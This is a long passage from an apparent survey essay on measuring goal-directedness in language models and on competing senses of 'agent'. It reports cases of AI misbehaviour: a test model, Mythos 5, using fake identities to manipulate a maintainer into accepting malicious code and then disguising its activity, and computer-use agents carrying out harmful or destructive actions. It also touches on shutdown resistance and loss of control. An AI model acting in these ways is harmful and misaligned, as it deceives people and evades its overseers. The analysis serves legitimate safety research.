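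The choice of variables matters even more. If utility can depend on a system's own actions, any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score, which brings back the trivial answer. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative. The score may also be misleadingly low if the investigator leaves out the variable that the system is directed towards. They therefore treat MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goal-directedness.

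The evidence also comes only from the circumstances in which the investigator observes the system. Levine imagines wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat now cools the room further as it gets colder, because it signals more strongly for "heat". For a single decision, the normal thermostat does as well as possible at keeping the temperature on target and the rewired one does as badly as possible, so the unsigned measure gives both the same perfect score. Someone who thinks a real goal should survive a change of wiring needs a test that changes the wiring. Some broader accounts of agency require such a test.

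### Does the system use the ability it has?

MEG doesn't distinguish between a system that fails because it can't do better and one that fails because it doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

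$$GD = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{full}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

where $R_\pi$ is the system's actual result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the result the system would get by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means that the system does no better than chance.

Two systems with identical behaviour can be equally goal-directed under one definition but not under another. Suppose both face the four actions above and take the best one 70% of the time. The first always takes the action it judges best, but is right only 70% of the time. The second always knows which action is best, but takes it deliberately only 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all four. If the first system's errors fall evenly on the other three actions, both have a MEG of 0.64 bits. On Everitt and colleagues'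 measure, the first scores (0.7 − 0.25)/(0.7 − 0.25) = 1, and the second scores (0.7 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.6.

To apply the formula, we have to find out what a system could have done. Everitt and colleagues use tasks that can be split into parts, and they test the system on each part separately. In the simplest task, a language model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%.

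1. The experimenters first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors.
2. They simulate the tower task by adding errors of this size to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that then look tallest.
3. The average height of the simulated towers estimates what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully as it did in step 1.

The second task was to divide blocks of known heights into two towers as equal in height as possible. The third also required building the towers, while some actions failed at random and Wikipedia excerpts appeared as distractions. The last combined everything, including the measuring.

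Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, though they may have fallen slightly short on the tasks that required measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without doing so.

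Scores on this measure were distinct from performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was all they had to do. When they also had to plan it, they did no better than the other models, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

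All eight models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method works only for tasks that divide into parts, and it assumes that a model tries harder on a short task than on a long one. A model might also do worse on the long task because a long conversation confuses it. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task, so the length of the conversation does not fully explain the worse results. The models might also have been pursuing another goal, such as the brevity that their developers trained into them. The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so a system that neglects this goal for another would score low even if it pursued the other goal strongly.

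Persistence is another aspect of goal-directedness. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to pressure to pursue competing ones. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Persistence and effort need separate scores, because a system could keep the same goal while putting little effort into it, or work hard at whichever goal it encountered most recently.

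### Looking for goals inside the system

Some researchers have looked for goal-directedness in a model's internal values. This is different from asking whether a network searches internally, since a system might be aimed at a goal without comparing alternatives.

Xu and Rivera define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability that one method would produce it divided by the probability that another would. The first method invents a random reward function and finds a policy that does well on it. The second chooses actions at random. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of policies from each method gives a policy an 80% chance of having come from the first, its goal-directedness is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A stricter version compares sparse reward functions, which reward only a few events, with dense ones, which reward many. Xu and Rivera expect sparse rewards to favour policies that look further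 ahead.

The language-model experiment varied how many tokens supplied the training signal, which was easier to vary than rewards. Copies of the model Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics problems, some with a signal from a single random token in each text and others with a signal from every token. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds by their internal numerical values, and could still do so with copies trained on a different set of problems. It placed copies trained with a signal from ten tokens per text in between.

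This shows that the density of the training signal has a detectable effect. It is weak evidence about goals, because a model that learns from one token per text is still learning to predict text, and nobody has shown that it looks further ahead or aims at anything. In the small artificial environments where the original definition applies directly, the classifiers Xu and Rivera tried could not adequately tell policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. In a simulated taxi game they could, but tests of whether the classifiers had detected goal-directedness were inconclusive.

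Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to move to a goal square on a grid it could see in full. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, with ten grids of each type and ten attempts at each grid.

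All the model's moves were optimal on open floors, but only 67% were optimal in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the model responded to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the experimenters removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

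Arghal and colleagues then used the probes to test whether some of the model's mistakes made sense given its internal picture of the grid. One probe reconstructed the grid from the model's internal values. It identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. They compared the model's moves with the best moves on the reconstructed grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many of the failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

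Judging a model's moves against its own map makes sense, since a traveller with a bad map may still be determined to arrive. But the evidence is mixed. Some wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance, and overall the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one. About 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the reconstructed grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute this gap to reducing a blurred position to a single square. Allowing several candidate positions raised the reconstructed grid's figure above the real grid's, but it also gave each move more ways to count as right.

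Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time just before the model's written reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, though the rate for guessing would be about 0.1%.

Neither probe shows that the model used this information. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal values in single layers at the places the probes read from, the model's choices did not change. They changed only when the experimenters altered all the layers at once, at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, altering the decoded routes usually changed the route the network took. Keeping track of the goal square also doesn't show that a model is aiming for it, since a model told to avoid that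 square would have to keep track of it too.

### When goal-directedness is a fault

For Everitt and colleagues, low goal-directedness means that a model makes too little effort. In *Just Do It!? Computer-Use Agents Exhibit Blind Goal-Directedness* (2025), Shayegani, Hines and colleagues use "blind goal-directedness" for the opposite problem, a bias towards pursuing a goal regardless of whether doing so is feasible, safe, reliable or appropriate in context. They studied it in computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by clicking and typing as a person would.

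They wrote 90 tasks, 30 for each of three patterns:

- The instruction looks harmless, but the context makes it harmful. An agent has to copy a text file into a comment on somebody's post, and the file turns out to contain a death threat.
- The instruction leaves something open. An agent has to run a script that tidies a folder, but there are two scripts and one deletes everything.
- The goal is contradictory or impossible. An agent has to protect confidential files by giving everyone permission to read and change them, or create a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a disk. Some agents that failed at the second task kept trying with riskier commands until the machine would no longer start.

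Another language model judged the records. On average, the nine models showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3%. Rates of blind goal-directedness ranged from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Prompts that told the agents to consider safety or reflect before acting reduced these rates but left substantial risk. Two small models had above-average rates of blind goal-directedness but completed few of the undesired actions, mainly because they were less capable.

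Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks through pilot runs until they reliably provoked the behaviour, so the 80.8% is not an estimate of how often agents behave this way in everyday use. The judge may also have been slightly too strict. In a sample of 48 records from one model, it caught every case that human raters had identified, but about one in eleven of its flags was a false alarm.

An agent that guesses from the file names which of the two scripts to run is blindly goal-directed according to Shayegani and colleagues, because it rushes to finish the task. But if the goal is a tidy folder, Everitt and colleagues would count the same guess as *low* goal-directedness, because the agent could have read both files first and failed to use that ability. Gemini's decision to measure each block only once is a similar failure.

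In the contradictory task, how goal-directed the agent is depends on which goal is meant. An agent that opens the files to everyone is highly directed at carrying out the literal instruction but works against the instruction's stated purpose. Calling an agent "more goal-directed" is therefore neither praise nor criticism until somebody specifies the goal. A developer who trained agents to score higher on Everitt and colleagues' measure might stop them from guessing but not from obeying an instruction at the expense of its purpose.

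### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a system fits the formal model the investigator chose. They still see some value in such measures, but want researchers to state the assumptions prominently and use the methods only in suitable settings. As an alternative, they recommend simulating agents in realistic surroundings and watching how goal-directed behaviour develops.

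Their case includes three puzzles for MEG. In the first, a mouse wanders about a grid that contains no cheese. They argue that every strategy is then optimal, so wandering at random cannot be distinguished from pursuing cheese, and that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a mouse scores zero for goal-directedness towards cheese if nothing it does affects whether it gets the cheese. In that case every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random policy with that expected utility is to choose uniformly among all the actions. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese therefore predicts its actions no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But they are equal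 only because they all score zero, which on this scale means that none of them is goal-directed at all.

A hungry mouse that searches every corner of the empty grid also scores zero, although most people would say it is looking for cheese. An investigator would have to put cheese in the grid to find out whether it is, which fits MacDermott and colleagues' warning about missing evidence.

The second puzzle replaces the mouse with a stone, which cannot move. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the theorem may already cover this case, and it does if the model correctly gives the stone only one option, since $\log_2 1 = 0$. But suppose an investigator wrongly gives it three options, left, right and stay, with cheese on one side. The stone always stays, so it never gets the cheese. The best noisy optimizer now predicts that the stone will avoid the cheese by staying or by moving the other way, with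 equal probability. This gives "stay" a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3, so the stone scores $\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.58$ bits for avoiding the cheese. The error is in the description of the stone, but it supports Rajcic and Søgaard's point that the result depends on the model.

In the third puzzle, a black hole takes the place of the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether the theorem applies depends on how one formalizes the case. They are right about the theorem's wording, which requires that the causal diagram contain no path from the mouse's choice to the outcome. Somebody could draw an arrow there even though the outcome is always the same. But the proof requires only that every policy have the same expected utility, so the score is zero with or without the arrow.

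Everitt and colleagues' approach handles such cases less well than MEG, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that it could in theory handle them by taking ability into account. When every policy gives the same result, acting at random is as good as making full use of one's abilities, so the approach's formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

Their more general objections to looking inside a system are that different systems may store the same goal in entirely different ways, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse looking for cheese is aware only of looking for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train classifiers to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

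This result is less damaging than it looks. Xu and Rivera, like Arghal and colleagues, read a network's activity while it was working, which may be much easier to interpret than its weights. A few classifiers also failed to find a difference, but running the networks on examples of each task might have revealed one. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* takes the opposing view that interventions can distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilize information about their goals.

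The granularity problem is harder, and the theorem about causal influence doesn't address it. It can be unclear whether the mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese, or relief from hunger, or whether a tennis player wants to win or to win in under an hour. One can add a condition to any description of a goal, and the two versions may predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone has tested. MEG then gives both the same score. If the only cheese in the grid is cheddar, "get cheese" and "get cheddar" predict the mouse's movements equally well.

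Adding some brie would distinguish between these two goals. In general, an experiment can distinguish between any two goals that would lead to different actions in some situation the investigator can create. But no finite set of experiments rules out every finer description, so behaviour never identifies one exact goal. Dennett's intentional stance allows for this, since several interpretations can be equally good if they predict equally well.

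Rajcic and Søgaard are right that an MEG score describes a relation between a system and a chosen model, but that doesn't make the score subjective, because there can be objective facts about relations. Two investigators who agree on the utility function, the variables and the environment will calculate the same MEG for the same policy, just as two physicists who agree on a frame of reference will calculate the same speed for a train. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument does count against unqualified statements such as "this model is highly goal-directed", which leave out the goal, the alternatives and the test.

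## What makes a system an agent?

Researchers can agree on how strongly a system is aimed at a goal and still disagree about whether it is an agent. The word "agent" has established meanings in several disciplines, and not all of them depend on goals. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium where philosophers and AI researchers compared their uses of the word and disagreed about whether an agent needs consciousness, a body or goals of its own.

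### Four senses of "agent"

AI textbooks define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as wheels or a screen. A motion-sensitive light switch is an agent by this definition, since it detects movement and turns on a lamp. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) traces the wording to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook. Reinforcement learning keeps this broad sense and adds a reward.

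A program that reads handwritten digits is a borderline case. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that people don't usually call such programs agents, because they only predict and classify. But if a post office connects the program to a sorting machine, the program's labels determine where letters go. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser argued in 1997 that a program is an agent only with respect to some environment, which fits this case.

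Another tradition, which starts from biology, reserves the word for systems that keep themselves going. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, summarizes its most widely used definition, which comes from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues and has three conditions:

- Individuality: the system creates its own boundary, so that no observer has to draw one.
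- Normativity: some outcomes are good or bad for the system itself, because its existence depends on them.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system actively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings.

A sponge larva appears to qualify as an agent. It has only a precursor of a nervous system, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A virus is a borderline case, because it does nothing outside a cell and depends on the cell's machinery inside one. Barandiaran told the symposium that current AI systems don't meet the conditions for agency and may be a form of intelligence without it.

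*A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance* describes the standard view in philosophy, on which agents have intentional mental states and perform intentional actions. Opening a window is usually an intentional action, but sneezing is not. Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reasons. For Donald Davidson, a reason consists of a belief and a favourable attitude, which together justify and cause the action. For example, someone opens a window because they want fresh air and believe that opening it will let some in.

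A company is a borderline case. As Fourie recounts, Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's rules and chain of command turn its members' decisions into a decision of its own. Manuel Velasquez replied that only the members have real intentions, and that people treat the company as if it had them too.

In the software industry, an agent is a product that carries out tasks with tools. Typically it is a language model that can call functions to change a calendar, send a message or edit code. A chatbot whose only tool is web search is a borderline case, since it changes nothing outside the conversation.

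| System | Perceives and acts | Maintains itself as an organism | Acts for reasons | Carries out tasks with tools, as a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion-sensitive light switch | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sponge larva | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes, through its staff | No | Disputed | No |
| Coding agent built on a language model | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

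All five are agents in the textbook sense, so calling something an agent in that sense reveals little about it. Mixing the senses can also falsely reassure people. For example, someone might argue that only agents can resist being switched off, that language models are not agents, and that therefore no language model can resist being switched off. The first premise is plausible in the textbook sense, because resisting requires perceiving and acting. The second is true in the biological sense. But no single sense makes both plausible. The first premise fails in the biological sense, because a program that doesn't maintain itself the way an organism does might still avoid being switched off in order to finish a task.

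### Scoring one system on three proposals

Some recent proposals treat agency as a combination of several dimensions, and a real case helps to compare them. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a cyber-security test of Mythos 5, a language model that Anthropic had not released. According to Fourie, the model pursued the goal it had been given by researching the maintainers of some software, creating several fake identities and trying to manipulate a maintainer into approving malicious code. When somebody challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless.

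*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the ways a system can act on the world. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason. Mythos 5 scores high on all three. It could set up identities and contact people, it kept working towards its goal when it met resistance, and it knew enough about people to attempt a deception. Its score is no lower because the testers gave it the goal.

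The pillars have no common unit, so nobody can add them up. The paper claims that people are at serious risk of losing control of a system only if it has all three, and that removing any one would prevent most such risks. The pillars therefore behave more like factors in a product than terms in a sum, because a zero for any one makes the whole product zero.

It is hard to find a system with no affordances at all, though. The paper's example is a person with locked-in syndrome, but many people with this condition can move their eyes and spell out messages. The paper also acknowledges that an AI system on a sealed-off computer has some affordances through the people who operate it.

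The threshold for having a goal is also very low. According to the paper, a classifier trained in the ordinary way has no goal, but one whose training gives double weight to one answer has a preference. Suppose that two programs estimate the chance that a scan shows a tumour, and that the second gives double weight to "tumour". When the real chance is $p$, the second program reports

$$\frac{2p}{2p + (1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

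This exceeds one half whenever $p$ is above 1/3. If each program flags scans it rates above one half, they differ only on scans with a real chance between 1/3 and 1/2. It seems strange that this difference should separate a system with a goal from one without. A defender could answer that the second program is only very slightly goal-directed, but then the size of a pillar matters more than its presence, and the paper gives no way to measure that size.

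Fourie's typology classifies the agency a system might have as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. This gives eight combinations, of which Fourie calls three conventional, three contested and two controversial. Mythos 5 acting alone would be an individual non-human agent, and the moral and legal versions of that are the two controversial combinations. The typology therefore classifies the claim that Mythos 5 is an agent, but doesn't give the system a score.

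Its main benefit is that it separates legal from moral agency. A company can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits without a court first deciding whether it has a conscience. Legal agency also differs from legal personhood. A newborn is a legal person because it has rights, but it cannot take on duties by signing a contract. Legislators could likewise consider giving an AI system some legal powers or duties without deciding that it is a moral agent.

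The typology works less well for groups of AI systems. A thousand copies of Mythos 5 working together would seem to fall under "collective, legal, non-human", which Fourie calls conventional. But that category is conventional because it includes companies and states, which act through people whom a court can question.

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, starts from active inference, a theory on which living things survive by minimizing surprise. They can do so by revising their expectations or by changing the world to match them. Kapelko defines an agent as something that sustains itself through a balance of curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity draws the agent to situations that it predicts badly, so that it can improve its predictions. Empowerment is the most information that the agent's actions $A$ can carry about the resulting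 state $S$:

$$\max_{p(a)} \big[ H(S) - H(S \mid A) \big]$$

Here $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the result, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains when the action is known. The maximum is over all ways of distributing probability among the actions. If a program has four commands and each reliably produces a different result, its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If two of the commands do the same thing, it falls to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, and if no command has any effect, it is zero.

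Mythos 5 probably increased its empowerment, since each fake identity gave it new ways to affect what happened. But it doesn't sustain itself, because people pay for and run its computers, so it fails the definition as stated. Kapelko also proposes a numerical score, calculated by finding a reward function that accounts for the system's behaviour and measuring how far it is from an ideal agent's. A short description of one incident doesn't contain enough information to calculate this score.

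The definition needs more work before anyone relies on such a score. Kapelko concedes that it rests on "rather weak formal grounds". In the formula, a system minimizes a weighted sum that includes empowerment, so it would try to lose control of its surroundings unless the weight on empowerment is negative. Kapelko's evidence is that six goals that would help with almost any other goal, such as acquiring resources and preserving oneself, can each be classified as curiosity, empowerment or both. This is weak support, since acquiring resources is already close to gaining control. Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning, also objected at the symposium that empowerment captures a system's influence on its environment but shifts attention away from the system's goals and onto control.

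So Mythos 5 is highly agentic on the three pillars, a controversial case in Fourie's typology, and not an agent on Kapelko's active-inference definition. These classifications are compatible because the pillars concern the danger a system poses, the typology concerns its moral or legal status, and Kapelko's definition concerns its resemblance to a living thing.

### Is agency a natural kind?

A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is divided, regardless of what people find convenient. Gold is a standard example, since every gold atom has 79 protons and no other atom does. Sceptics doubt that anything comparable unites agents. On their view, "agent" is a convenient summary of separate facts about how a system maintains its boundary, models itself and processes information. The summary works well for people because these features occur together in them. It may be misleading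 for AI systems, which can have some of the features without the others.

*Nature, Agency, and the Nature of Agency* discusses a related view held by the philosopher Elijah Millgram. He thinks that the word "agent" works as Ludwig Wittgenstein thought "game" does. Games resemble one another in various ways, but no feature is common to them all.

Chai and Railton offer a way to accept this variety without giving up the category. They describe agency by a profile of seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, choosing between actions, planning, learning from mistakes, and doing all this without outside control. They call the seven together a "functional kind" because the capacities combine to let a system, for example, pursue a goal over time in changing circumstances. A grain of sand carried by a current might follow the same path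 as a sponge larva, but only the larva's path is best explained by saying that the larva is using what it senses to accomplish something.

This is a good reason to think that the category is useful to science. It doesn't give agency a sharp boundary, since the larva can't plan and the light switch has almost none of the seven capacities. Nor does it unite the four senses, because a system could have all seven capacities without being alive. Whether agency is a natural kind depends partly on what "natural kind" means. On a looser view, associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, a kind is a category that proves useful in a successful science, and by that standard agency has as good a claim to be a kind as many categories in biology.

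Sceptics also have a more practical worry that people who think of agency as a natural kind may imagine an ideal agent that maximizes expected utility, and expect real agents to become more like it as they improve. Sceptics reply that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without being exploitable. For example, somebody with no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer can refuse to change careers unless the new one is definitely better.

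But this objection applies only to the claim that capable agents must maximize utility. One can reject that claim and keep the concept of agency, because most accounts of agency don't depend on it. Barandiaran's conditions and Anscombe's question don't mention utility. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* starts from the utility maximizer of decision theory, but it also counts systems that maximize only approximately as agents, and it reports broad agreement that agency involves more than maximizing.

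### Does agency belong to the system or to its relationships?

Drawing on sociology and anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue that something is an agent when others treat it as answerable for what it does. They reject the assumption that agency is a property of an individual system, and they think it makes no sense to describe AI models as having "increasing agency", as though it were a quantity inside them.

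To show what computer scientists leave out, Timaite and Castelle compare six definitions from the 1990s on two dimensions taken from linguistic anthropology. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means being open to praise or blame, having a right to act and having a duty to act. All six definitions include control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any accountability, in the form of obligations. Timaite and Castelle picked these definitions as typical examples rather than surveying the field, so the result is only illustrative.

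They cite some evidence that a system's status as an agent varies with the observer and the setting. In one experiment, some people who talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not. California has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate. To test present-day AI agents, they ask whether a user would blame one for a failure, expect it to answer for its actions, or give it a present and expect something in return. They think these questions still sound absurd. They also suspect that calling a product an agent helps its maker avoid blame.

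However, part of their case depends on facts about individual systems. They say that blaming a current model is pointless because it doesn't keep learning, and that its explanations may have little to do with what produced its output. Both are properties of the model that engineers might change. A more accurate conclusion is that accountability requires both a suitable system and people who hold it to account.

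The relational account is also little help in predicting behaviour. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to manipulate was in the same danger whether or not anyone considered the model answerable. Timaite and Castelle are sceptical of research on deception by AI models because some experimenters tell a model to want something and so treat it as an agent from the start. That criticism of those experiments is fair, but it applies less to the Mythos 5 test if, as Fourie suggests, the deception served intermediate goals that nobody had explicitly programmed.

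### The case against speaking of machine agency

In *Ethics and Information Technology*, Eloïse Soulier (2026) asks "Should we speak of machine agency?" and argues against extending the concept to machines. One reason other writers give for caution is that a borrowed word keeps its old associations. Someone who hears that a program "decided" to refuse a loan may assume that it understood the applicant's situation. Using the word for programs may also lead people to think of human decisions as the kind of thing a program makes.

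The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi told the symposium that language models are not agents in any meaningful sense. She argued that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in text. She sees people treating them as agents as a more immediate risk than the models becoming agents. According to Facal, Marion Korosec-Serfaty presented research suggesting that transparency and explanations can even strengthen the impression that a system reasons. Alexis Morin-Martel warned that as chatbots become harder to tell apart from humans, we may start to suspect that the person we are talking to isn't a genuine agent, and stop treating them as someone who can explain or apologize.

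Calling machines agents also raises concerns about responsibility. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues criticize philosophers who include the behaviour of computers in moral agency, and recommend keeping people and machines conceptually distinct. Brey (2014) proposes an alternative vocabulary in which technology can be a moral factor in a situation without being a moral agent.

Writers can keep the word "agency" and still protect human responsibility. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* uses "artificial agency" for behaviour that appears goal-directed but comes from programmed or trained objectives, and "delegated agency" when people authorize and limit it for a particular purpose. It denies that such systems have moral agency and places responsibility on the people who design them and delegate to them. Many opponents of "machine agency" want this conclusion, and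 the paper reaches it by qualifying the word rather than banning it. The weakness of this approach is that people tend to drop adjectives in conversation.

Another common argument is that AI systems receive their goals from outside, whereas real agents set their own. The philosopher Jeff Sebo replied at the symposium that biology and upbringing shape human goals too, and warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people. Sebo prefers to distinguish three levels of agency. Minimal agency requires goal-directed, adaptive behaviour; intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions; and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on these and revise them for reasons. A critic could still say that a person can reject their upbringing, while a language model can't reject its training. That objection concerns rational agency, and many animals wouldn't meet that standard either.

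Dominic Martin, an ethicist at the symposium, considers anything an agent if it represents the world, has goals or preferences, and acts on both. He thinks the threshold may be lower than people assume. Even if he and Hattiangadi stopped using the word "agent", they could still disagree about whether anything inside a language model should be called a belief or a preference.

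## Does using one word for several notions slow research?

Martin and Hattiangadi disagree about what language models are like, so the ambiguity of "agent" has probably not slowed them much. In other cases, using one word for several notions could waste researchers' time or lead them into mistakes that take time to correct. Describing how this might happen is much easier than showing how often it does.

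### Equivocation, false comparisons and duplicated work

The most direct harm comes from arguments that switch senses partway through. For example, someone could argue that mesa-optimizers behave coherently in unfamiliar situations, that the maze network that heads for red objects instead of doors is a mesa-optimizer, and that the network will therefore pursue red objects wherever it is placed. The first premise is plausible only in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires internal search. The second may be true only in the broader sense Mikulik usually had in mind, which covers any trained model that acts as if it had the wrong goal.

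A shared word can also make two results look comparable when they aren't. LaCroix and colleagues quote two accounts of introspection in language models. On the first, the model must correctly report a fact that a stronger model could not work out, even with access to the first model's training data. On the second, the model only has to be able to describe some aspect of its internal state. Suppose a model correctly reports that it is leaning towards "yes", but a stronger model could have predicted this from the training data. The report counts as introspection only on the second account, so a list of "models that can introspect" drawn from both kinds of study would mix two abilities. Scores for goal-directedness have the same problem, since some measure predictability in bits and others measure the fraction of its ability that a system uses.

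The opposite problem, having several names for one idea, can lead researchers to duplicate work. For example, the formula for Cross and colleagues' Boltzmann optimizer also describes the ideal result of training a language model with a KL penalty. With equal starting probabilities, the same formula gives MacDermott and colleagues' noisy optimizer and the distribution Wentworth uses to express utility in bits. A researcher who searched only for work on "optimizers" could miss a theorem about KL penalties and prove it again.

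It is unknown whether anyone has done so with this formula, but ecologists describe the practical difficulty. *Decluttering Seed Dispersal Modes* (2026) points out that reviewers can miss relevant papers if they leave out a synonym, but may have far more articles to screen if they search for every redundant term.

### Dirty concepts

The philosopher Javier Gomez-Lavin calls a term a "dirty concept" if it conceals philosophical assumptions that could cause trouble. His example is working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind for a short time and use it. He argues that cognitive scientists often implicitly build ideas such as volition and agency into it. If working memory requires volition, the concept expands to cover all of cognition and can no longer explain much as one mechanism among others. According to Gomez-Lavin, researchers often use the broad concept in a paper's abstract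 and introduction, then measure something much more specific in the methods and results.

In 2023, after Gomez-Lavin gave a talk in a series for alignment researchers, some of them applied his diagnosis to their own field. General descriptions of the risk that AI poses to humanity often call AI systems agents. The word might be meant as it is used in reinforcement learning, biology or the philosophy of mind, and borrowing from the last two does not help if their concepts are also dirty. The researchers began listing other terms that might have the same problem, including "values", "optimization", "planning", "deception" and "the AI system", which can mean a model or a character the model is simulating.

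LaCroix and colleagues give an example of a broad claim that rests on a narrow procedure. A well-known paper by Jason Wei and colleagues showed how to get a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Its title says that this "elicits reasoning", but its text leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", so someone who reads only the title comes away with a stronger claim than the text makes. The gap did not stop other researchers from using the method, which is now a standard part of how reasoning models work. A mismatch between a title and a measurement is therefore a reason to look for harm, but it doesn't by itself show how much harm there was, if any.

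Gomez-Lavin doesn't want to drop dirty concepts, since that would throw away something useful. He proposes collecting the operational definitions of working memory that researchers use across a wide range of articles, and keeping an explicit map of them. Such a map is technically called an ontology, though a reader of the alignment version remarked that "ontology" is as ambiguous as "agency". Gomez-Lavin calls his approach "productive pessimism" because it assumes that people are misusing the concept and tries to work with the variety of definitions.

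### Names that suggest conclusions

A name can mislead people even when they all have the same definition. In the 1970s the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized the habit of giving parts of a program names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was meant to demonstrate. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that G0034 understood anything. Another option was a name that described what the code did, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER.

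Turner makes the same complaint about alignment researchers in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024). One example is "reward", which in reinforcement learning means a number that determines how training changes a network, but in everyday speech means something people want. The name makes it natural to expect that a trained system will want high reward, although whether it will is a factual question about what training produces. Turner prefers "reinforcement", which is not perfectly neutral but has fewer connotations.

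Turner also estimates that these "word games" probably wasted about 3,000 hours of Turner's own life, roughly a year and a half of full-time work. This seems to be the only published estimate of what anyone in alignment has lost to misleading terms, and it is one person's guess, with no way to tell how those hours would otherwise have gone. Another participant in the discussion, also without data, blamed the word "optimization" for much of the slow progress of early alignment research, because it hides questions such as which feedback loop raises the quantity and what else the loop affects.

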